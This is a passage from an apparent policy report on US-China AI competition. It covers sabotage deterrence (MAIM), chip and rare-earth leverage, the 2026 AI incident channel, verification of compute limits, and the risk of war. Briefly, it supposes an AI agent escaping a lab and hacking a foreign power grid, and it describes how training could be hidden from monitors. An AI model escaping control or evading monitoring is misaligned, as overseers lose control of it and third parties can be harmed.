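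Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that either government would attack the other's AI programme under present conditions. Superintelligence does not exist yet, officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and a government is unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat of sabotage may therefore become believable only when both sides are desperate and sabotage can no longer be kept limited.

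Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes towards threats of sabotage to change, as they did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the charge that such threats are aggressive, arguing that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. This argument might be sound, but no court exists to rule on it. A government whose data centres were attacked would decide for itself whether it was the victim, and it might sincerely believe that its project was for medicine and business.

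Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that fears it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

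The three numbers are judgements, and Delaney admits that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. The 25 percent is also only the chance of a delay of six months or more, and a lasting balance would require much more than that. Dividing the estimate into steps is still useful because it shows that even if each step were 80 percent likely, the whole chain would be only 51 percent likely.

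Delaney also describes a version that seems less likely to end in war, in which China sabotages American AI but offers to stop racing ahead itself. A China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably be willing to limit its own. The offer would give Washington a reason to bargain, whereas without it Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps, to arrive in some fields long before others, and to take years to affect factories and armies. There would be no single moment when one country could seize control, and so no specific event to prevent by force. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or an AI system causing serious harm on its own.

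He calls his strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to hurt by protecting its data centres, power grids and computer networks and practising how to work without them.

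In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should be able to survive the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. RAND has also argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with AI accidents and attacks. Governments that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

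| What the two governments must do | Under MAIM | Under Mazarr's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the other's AI | Prepare them and explain when they would happen | Promise never to make them |
| Their own data centres | Leave them exposed, but far from cities | Protect, hide and disperse them |
| Information about each other | Spy, and accept inspections | Spy, and give public assurances |
| Their own AI development | Stop short of fully automated AI research | Keep up with the rival |
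| What they must believe | Sudden dominance is possible and visible in time | Power will shift gradually |

The proposals conflict most directly over data centres. MAIM depends on them remaining vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to protect them. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of computer security, because rivals could then neither see their projects nor disrupt them quietly, and might turn to missiles instead. But weak security also lets rivals steal models, and criminals might get in too. One reason Anthropic gave for delaying its next training run in November 2026 was to protect its models better, so at least one leading company is moving in Mazarr's direction.

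Mazarr asks less of the two governments at first. A government with no intention of attacking gives up nothing by promising not to attack. For the same reason, the promise would prove little, and Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The United States could start protecting power grids without an agreement, because doing so is worthwhile whatever China does.

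His proposal also has a weakness, because if both countries try never to fall decisively behind, both have to race. It also depends heavily on gradual progress. He writes that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and the slow spread of AI through factories and armies supports him. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is some evidence against him, at least for software. If one country came close to dominance, the other would have to choose between keeping its promise and protecting itself. The protected data centres he proposes would make limited sabotage harder, which might prevent an attack altogether or make it much larger.

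For now Mazarr's approach looks safer, mainly because it does not oblige anyone to act on poor evidence. MAIM would become more attractive if inspections worked well, but governments that allowed such inspections could probably make an ordinary agreement and reserve the threat of sabotage for those who broke it. Hendrycks and Khoja say much the same when they call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Without agreed limits, a contest of sabotage could become less stable with repetition, as it does in Root's model.

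### Chips and rare earths

The two countries can also hurt each other by cutting off supplies. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to attack data centres, because both governments have already carried it out. A cut-off is also easier to reverse than an attack, since a government can reissue an export licence in a day.

American leverage comes from advanced chips, the software used to design them and the machines used to make them. Much of it depends on allies, since the best chips come from Taiwan and the best lithography machines from the Netherlands. China's leverage comes from rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several go into the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles, hard drives and factory robots. Rare earths are not especially rare, but separating them from each other is difficult and polluting. China mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines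 about 90 percent and makes over 90 percent of the strongest magnets.

A Chinese cut-off of magnets would do damage faster than an American cut-off of chips. A car factory can run out of magnets within weeks, while Chinese AI companies could keep using the chips they have and would fall behind over months or years. China's threat is therefore better suited to a short confrontation, and the American threat has more effect on the long competition.

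### From escalation to truce

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in several steps to 145 percent, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. On 4 April China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Shipments fell sharply, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

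China used its control of magnet supplies to loosen American restrictions on chips and chip design software. On 12 May, in Geneva, the two governments agreed to cut their new tariffs for 90 days, the United States to 30 percent and China to 10 percent. The United States soon complained that China was still holding back magnets, and it restricted sales of chip design software. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more magnet exports, and in July the United States lifted the software restrictions. It also let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described as part of the agreement on magnets.

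The dispute resumed in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, even if the products were made and sold entirely outside China. Beijing would review applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. These rules closely resembled the American controls on foreign chips made with American technology. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

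Neither side carried out its latest threat. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year. The United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year and cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 percent. China kept the licensing system it had created in April, and the United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

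The one-year suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. On 16 November Washington brought in its new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders were still bargaining after the original one-year truce, but their bargain had not stopped the United States from tightening its chip controls. Renewing the suspensions for another year would not remove either side's threat, because a government can quickly bring back a suspended rule.

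The events of 2025 support the idea that mutual dependence can limit a conflict. Both governments escalated until each saw what the other could do, and then retreated. But the events also show that the balance does not hold by itself. Restoring it took five rounds of talks between May and October, and then a summit. Each new confrontation began with a measure that one side considered routine and the other considered an attack.

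### Why the leverage wears out

A threat to cut off supplies weakens as the target becomes better able to replace them. Suppose a cut-off does 10 units of damage a month until the target finds another source, which takes 24 months. The total damage is 240 units. If the target builds up a six-month stockpile and enough spare capacity to replace the supplier in 12 months, the cut-off does damage for only six months, and the total falls to 60 units. The supplier has lost three-quarters of its leverage, although it may still sell as much as before.

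Cutting off supplies speeds up the target's efforts to reduce its dependence, because it shows the target how exposed it is. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China restricted rare earth exports to Japan. Japan then funded the expansion of Lynas, an Australian mining company, built up stockpiles and learned to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. But that took more than a decade, and losing the remaining 60 percent would still cause Japan a serious shortage.

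The American response in 2025 was faster and more expensive. In July the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, China can ruin new competitors by selling cheaply. An earlier owner of the company's mine went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. MP Materials planned to open a second, much larger magnet factory in 2028, so the United States would remain exposed to supply cut-offs for some years.

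China is also trying to become less dependent on American chips. Its regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 just after pressure from the Chinese government had helped make it available. Beijing evidently cared more about ending its dependence than about getting the extra chips.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union slowed a similar erosion by agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. Washington and Beijing could in principle agree to remain dependent on each other's supplies, but neither has shown any interest, and such an agreement would be hard to justify to voters or generals. Even with an agreement, companies would keep looking for safer suppliers.

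The two dependencies are unlikely to end at the same time. Building refineries and magnet factories takes several years and a lot of public money, but the methods are well known. The Dutch company ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to develop the most advanced lithography machines. If the United States ends its dependence first, China will lose its best response to the chip controls, and Washington will be able to tighten them with less fear. Washington was willing to tighten them three days before the Shenzhen summit, which may mean that it already worries less about magnets than it did in 2025, though one decision is weak evidence. Beijing therefore has a reason to trade its control of rare earths for lasting concessions on chips while the United States still depends on Chinese supplies.

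## What the two governments have agreed and what could make it last

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to limit how powerful a model either country may build. The published commitments are a few sentences long, and some of the stronger claims about what was agreed come only from interviews with American officials.

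### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit in California. The officials issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. No second round took place before Biden left office.

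The most specific commitment came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. The statement isn't a treaty and doesn't define human control. It rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself, but it may allow one that alerts a president to an attack and recommends a response within minutes.

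Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (The White House, 2026) announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the leaders also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing. They did create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which gave trade permanent bodies before AI had any.

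### The texts published in September

On 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. He said he wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump publicly rejected guardrails that same week (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

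Each government published its own list of results after the visit. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one, where AI is seventh of eight items.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
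| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |

The substance is the same. The difference in names probably does no harm, because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", but it could matter in a dispute. Most researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, so an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary model had caused it.

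A larger problem is that neither text defines what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

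The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts there thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The White House also limited what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

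### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent described his hopes for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings.

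Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

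The American side made two stronger claims. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the first version, this one probably would not cover a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua's account mentions neither claim. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

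The other claim is that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought guardrails would be good to have but "didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account doesn't include the phrase, and a financial news site's report of an interview is weak evidence for an agreement between governments. Even if the quotation is exact, it describes a shared wish for guardrails that they had not yet defined.

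It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Yonhap had assumed it would be the Shenzhen summit itself. The two presidents discussed AI there, but Xinhua reports no separate expert session and no exchange of testing methods. If their conversation was the promised dialogue, it produced much less than Bessent had hoped for.

On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that the two men had disagreed in much the same way in September.

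Trump's and Xi's positions are more compatible than they sound. Trump objects to worldwide rules, but a private alert channel between two governments wouldn't impose any. Xi's call for coordination doesn't commit China to anything specific. Both can therefore support the channel without contradicting what they said in Shenzhen. A binding limit on AI development, however, would require Trump to change his position and Xi to make his much more specific.

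### Why rivals cooperate on some matters

Rivals are most likely to cooperate when they face the same danger, when cooperating does not help one overtake the other, and when each can check what the other does. With AI, the first two conditions conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

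In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern about relative position as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a country gains from cooperating, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the country minds its rival gaining more. U is what cooperation is worth to the country after accounting for that concern.

Suppose the United States and China would each gain 5 from stopping a terrorist attack. Their gains are equal, so cooperation is worth 5 to each of them, however bitter their rivalry. Now suppose they exchange testing methods, and the United States gains 2 while China gains 3. The exchange is worth 2 − k to the United States, where k is the weight it puts on each point by which China gains more. The United States should agree unless k is above 2.

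A ceiling on the size of AI models is harder to agree on. The United States would be safer but would lose some of its lead, because China could keep building until it reached the same ceiling. If the United States gained 1 and China gained 5, the ceiling would be worth 1 − 4k to Washington, where k is the weight Washington gives to the difference between the two gains. Washington should refuse if k is above 0.25. Beijing would have the stronger reason to refuse a freeze at present levels.

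| Subject | Is the danger shared? | Cost to relative position | Can each side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes, if the incident crosses borders | Low | Only when the incident has visible effects |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Very low | Hardly at all |
| AI-enabled terrorism | Yes | Low, except for open-weight models | Partly |
| Testing methods | Mostly | Low to moderate | Not whether the other side uses them |
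| Limits on training | Disputed | High | Not yet |

#### Incident alerts

Imagine that an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Beijing mistakes this for an American attack and retaliates, doing the United States 100 units of harm. A warning that removes the risk prevents an expected 5 units of harm. If admitting the accident does Washington 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, it should send the warning.

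Now suppose engineers catch the escaped agent before it leaves the company's network. Beijing would never notice, so Washington wouldn't need to warn it to prevent retaliation and would probably keep quiet. Unless the two governments agree otherwise, they will mostly use the channel to report incidents that the other side would have discovered anyway. They will rarely report near misses, although both countries could learn a lot from them.

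A government could also misuse the channel by ordering a cyberattack and reporting it as an accident. Alerts would be more believable if the two sides agreed beforehand what evidence to include, such as records of the agent's actions and proof that the laboratory had shut it down.

#### Nuclear and other weapons

Neither government can verify that the other is keeping to the Lima statement, because neither can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command system. The statement may hold anyway, because no president wants to lose the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. A government would be more tempted to break it if it feared an attack that could kill its leaders or cut off their orders, because automatic retaliation would then seem like protection.

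Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin met for more than an hour in Shenzhen and discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) described the meeting as the first of its kind. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes.

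The understanding that Bessent described on other weapons is harder to keep. Speed is an advantage in shooting down drones or missiles, so each side would worry that the other was letting machines decide. Human approval can also become a formality. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each.

#### Terrorism and testing

AI-enabled terrorism looks like the best subject for further cooperation. Neither country gains if a small group uses AI to make a pathogen or a chemical weapon, and their police forces already work together on drug cases, which pose a similar problem. In September, Xinhua reported that American and Chinese agencies had jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. The same agencies could watch for suspicious orders of dangerous biological materials.

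Open-weight models would be the difficult part. Anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards, so Washington might ask Chinese companies to stop publishing their strongest models. China would lose much of its influence abroad if they did, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was mainly trying to help American companies.

Some testing methods are safer to share than others. A method for detecting whether a model deceives its developers helps both countries and reveals little, but a detailed test of whether a model can design a weapon contains questions and correct answers that would help someone build one. The two governments could start by sharing tests for deception. Neither would know whether the other used the tests honestly, but a country that ignored them would mostly endanger itself.

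### What it would take to verify a limit

A limit on AI development would need much better checking than an alert channel would. An inspector can't tell how capable a secret model is by looking at a building, so most proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model.

Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10^27 calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about a thousand trillion calculations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that during real training. A developer would need about 290,000 of these chips to reach the limit in 100 days. Each chip would draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so together they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a city of several hundred thousand people.

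Chips are the natural place to start, because few factories can make the best ones. Each government would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records. But the count would have to be very accurate. If a country had ten million such chips, the forbidden run would use only 2.9 percent of them, so inspectors who had found 97 percent could still miss the run. Current records are far from accurate enough. Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be enough for nearly four such runs at once.

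Monitoring data centres and their energy use provides a second check. Satellites can photograph a large building and its cooling equipment, and heat or electricity records can show whether it is running. They can't show whether it is training models or serving customers, because both use the same chips. Training does tend to make thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together, but a cheat could hide this pattern with batteries or meaningless calculations, or divide the work among several sites.

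Inspectors would therefore need evidence from the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random, and the developer would have to show that a permitted training run had produced the fingerprints on them.

Random checks can be effective even when inspectors examine few chips. If 2.9 percent of the declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 100 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. If the cheat spread the same run over a year, it would need only about 79,000 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 380 to have the same chance. Sampling covers only declared chips, so it would not find a warehouse that was missing from the list.

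Several parts of the method remain unproven:

- Nobody has shown that the recording system on a chip could resist a government that owned the chip and had years to tamper with it.
- Inspectors would have to check a developer's account of its training without seeing the model or its customers' data. Cryptographers have methods for this, but not ones that work cheaply on the largest models.
- Much of modern training consists of a model answering questions and learning from the results, which looks a lot like ordinary use.
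- Each country would suspect monitoring equipment that the other had designed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track or disable them.

The two governments would also have to lower the limit regularly as training methods improved. If better methods tripled what each chip could do every year, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing. That would take about 32,000 chips for 100 days and 45 megawatts of power, which would be much easier to hide, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

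Some limits could still work despite these problems. A ceiling far above what either country could hide would still prevent the largest projects, and spies and employees might reveal some cheating that inspectors missed. The two governments could also test the equipment in a few data centres before promising anything. For now, though, neither could be confident of detecting a determined violation, and the American government would be asking its companies to give up a lead without that confidence.

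### Whether a larger lead would help in talks

Anthropic expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive. This makes some sense. A government that is far ahead can stop for a few months without losing, so it can risk making the first concession. It also has more to offer, such as chips or access to its models. And China might prefer an agreement to a contest it expected to lose.

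The opposing view is that a country can't try to keep its rival permanently behind and also persuade that rival to trust it. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials were already objecting to American restrictions. Salib, too, doubts that China would accept a deal that left it in second place for good. On this view, each new restriction makes Beijing more likely to see a proposed safety limit as another way to hold it back.

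The events of 2026 give each side some support. China agreed to the alert channel while the chip controls were in force, and Xi received Trump three days after Washington had tightened them, so American pressure has not prevented cooperation that requires little sacrifice from either government. But the American lead has not produced any cooperation that requires more. In an interview on 20 November, Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but also said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

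The sceptics seem to have the better argument about a joint limit on training. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a larger American lead would make China even less willing to join a pause, unless Washington also promised it a share of the benefits. Anthropic's argument is stronger for steps that the United States can take alone.

This disagreement would matter less if each government could reliably verify how many chips the other has. They would need to trust each other less, and the leader could give up some of its advantage without fearing a secret project by the other. Until then, Washington has a reason to keep its lead as insurance, which Beijing has reason to resent.

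### Keeping the channel open

China has a record of closing channels when relations are bad. It suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing evidently saw refusing to talk as a way to show anger, but Washington wanted the line mainly for such moments.

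An AI channel could fail in the same way. It would be more likely to survive if technical staff ran it and both governments treated answering alerts as a duty regardless of the state of relations. Keeping chip controls out of the talks, as the Americans did in September, also helps, because a dispute over exports then need not end them. But China most wants to discuss chips, so excluding them leaves Washington with less to offer in return for difficult concessions.

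The present arrangement also depends heavily on two men who meet often. They expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written definition of an incident and a named office in each capital would be more likely to outlast them. The two offices could begin with a drill in which each sends the other a practice alert and times the reply. Both governments would learn whether the other's office answers, without revealing anything about their models.

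## What could break a stable rivalry

Deterrence and limited agreements work best when neither government expects the balance of power to change much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a peaceful bargain would. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future strength against its rival, but nobody can make it keep that promise. The rival may therefore attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

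### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states have a benefit of 1 to divide every year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's. Receiving 1 every year forever is then worth 10 today. A war would fix the shares permanently. On average, each side's share would equal its chance of winning, but the attacker would lose 0.1 a year to destruction. A state with a 0.6 chance of winning now would get (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5.0 from attacking.

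Now suppose the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5 next year. The most its rival can offer this year is the whole benefit, 1. From next year, the rival has to give the state only what it could then get by fighting, which is (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.0, or 3.6 at today's value. The best offer the state can believe is therefore worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than it would get by fighting now, so it attacks. If its chance were to fall only to 0.57, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 5.23, which is more than it would get by fighting now, and it would hold back.

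A binding promise would prevent the war. If the rising state could guarantee its rival 0.55 every year, the rival would get 5.5 instead of 5.0. The rising state would get 4.5, which is more than the 4.0 it could expect if its rival attacked.

A slower shift would also prevent war. If the chance fell to 0.55 next year and to 0.5 the year after, peace would be worth 5.05 in the first year, slightly more than war. In the second year, peace would be worth 4.6 and war 4.5.

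If a war destroyed more than 0.5 a year of the attacker's share, the state would never attack, however far its chance of winning was about to fall, because accepting the whole benefit for even a single year would be worth more. A nuclear war would be much more destructive than that, so the commitment problem is a weak reason to expect a deliberate all-out war between the United States and China. It is a better reason to expect a less destructive attack, such as hacking the rival's data centres, which might then escalate.

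Either country could see itself as the declining one. China would if an American company seemed close to AGI, and the United States would if China learned to make the best chips without foreign tools. A country with a temporary lead can also expect to decline, because its chance of winning will fall when its rival catches up. A lead of a few months could therefore frighten the follower and also tempt the leader to act while it is still ahead.

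The risk of an early strike depends on how much military strength leaders expect from AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the wartime advantage of having AGI first is easy to overstate, because the enemy would adapt and quick victories over great powers are hard to achieve. Leaders who believed this would expect a smaller shift in power and have less reason to strike early.

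### The Manhattan trap and the triple risk

In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such a race would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a US race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders assume the same, they have strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that hurrying makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a government which kept control could use the AI against its own citizens.

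This argument works well against anyone who thinks that the prize is decisive and that the rival knows it. If the prize is smaller, the rival has less reason to attack, but there is also less reason to race. The argument is weaker against a government that expects to finish in secret or thinks its rival will dismiss superintelligence as fantasy until it is too late. It also gives little guidance to a country whose rival is already racing and will not stop.

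In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk": the other side might take the lead, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They worry more about miscalculation than about a deliberate preventive war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win. One might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

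Like Chan, they see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to win a race could start one by frightening an uncommitted China into competing, which would make the United States less safe. The risk exists even if Beijing's aims are uncertain.

One proposed first step is joint research on AI safety, so that whichever country built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. But this research would do little to ease a rival's fear of domination, because an AI that reliably obeys its government may look more threatening to other governments than one that does not.

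### Sudden jumps in capability

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability, letting selected organisations use it to repair their software before others could attack it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

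On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

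If Chinese officials learned of such a discovery from the news, they would have to consider the worst case, because they could not know how long the US government had known about the weaknesses or whether American agencies could already read some Chinese messages. They might respond by cutting networks off, changing how commanders communicate, or putting forces on alert in case orders stopped getting through. American officials could mistake any of these steps for preparations for war.

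Jumps like these are less dangerous if they do not last. Two companies found cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a Chinese company may be able to find them too. Countries can also move to safer encryption, although this does not protect messages that a rival has already recorded. The best way to limit the danger is probably to give defenders everywhere enough information to protect themselves before attackers learn the method, but this is harder when the defenders include the rival's armed forces.

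Mythos Preview caused no visible crisis between the two governments, and Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. The cryptographic findings are too recent to judge.

### Hidden models and the length of the race

The cryptographic findings show that unreleased models can matter to national security before outsiders know what they can do. Fearon's 1995 article explains why such secrecy can lead to war. States know their own strength better than their rivals do, and they often gain by exaggerating or hiding it. Hiding is especially attractive with cyber weapons, because a government that demonstrated a secret flaw in its rival's networks would show its strength but lead the rival to repair the flaw.

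Distrust makes the secrecy worse. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, Washington sees Chinese AI as a challenge to the whole international system, while Beijing thinks American talk of security hides an attempt to contain China.

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI arrives, because states misjudge a rival when they do not know what it has built, what it intends or what it would not tolerate. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expected AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so she thought a quicker and more open race could be safer than a slow and secret one. AGI might later reduce misunderstandings by helping governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or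 sanctions.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that the speed of AI development is itself a danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks companies already take shortcuts under pressure. In 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Governments would also have little time to work out how to handle an AI crisis, though the ideas and habits that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable took many years to develop.

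The disagreement is partly about how long the danger lasts. If each year of uncertainty brings a 1 percent chance of war through misjudgement, the total risk over 25 years is about 22 percent. A two-year sprint to AGI would then be safer only if the chance of war stayed below about 12 percent a year and the uncertainty ended when AGI arrived. The uncertainty may continue, because a country with AGI could still hide what its system can do.

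Brundage seems to have the better argument about speed. In the earlier example, one large drop in a state's chance of winning led to war, but two drops half that size did not. His timeline also looks more realistic than Kreps's, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. But Kreps is right that secrecy makes any timeline more dangerous.

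Her brakes include checks on computing power and energy use, and published test results, which a government could release without revealing how its models work. None of these would rule out a secret discovery made with ordinary amounts of computing power.

### A crisis over Taiwan

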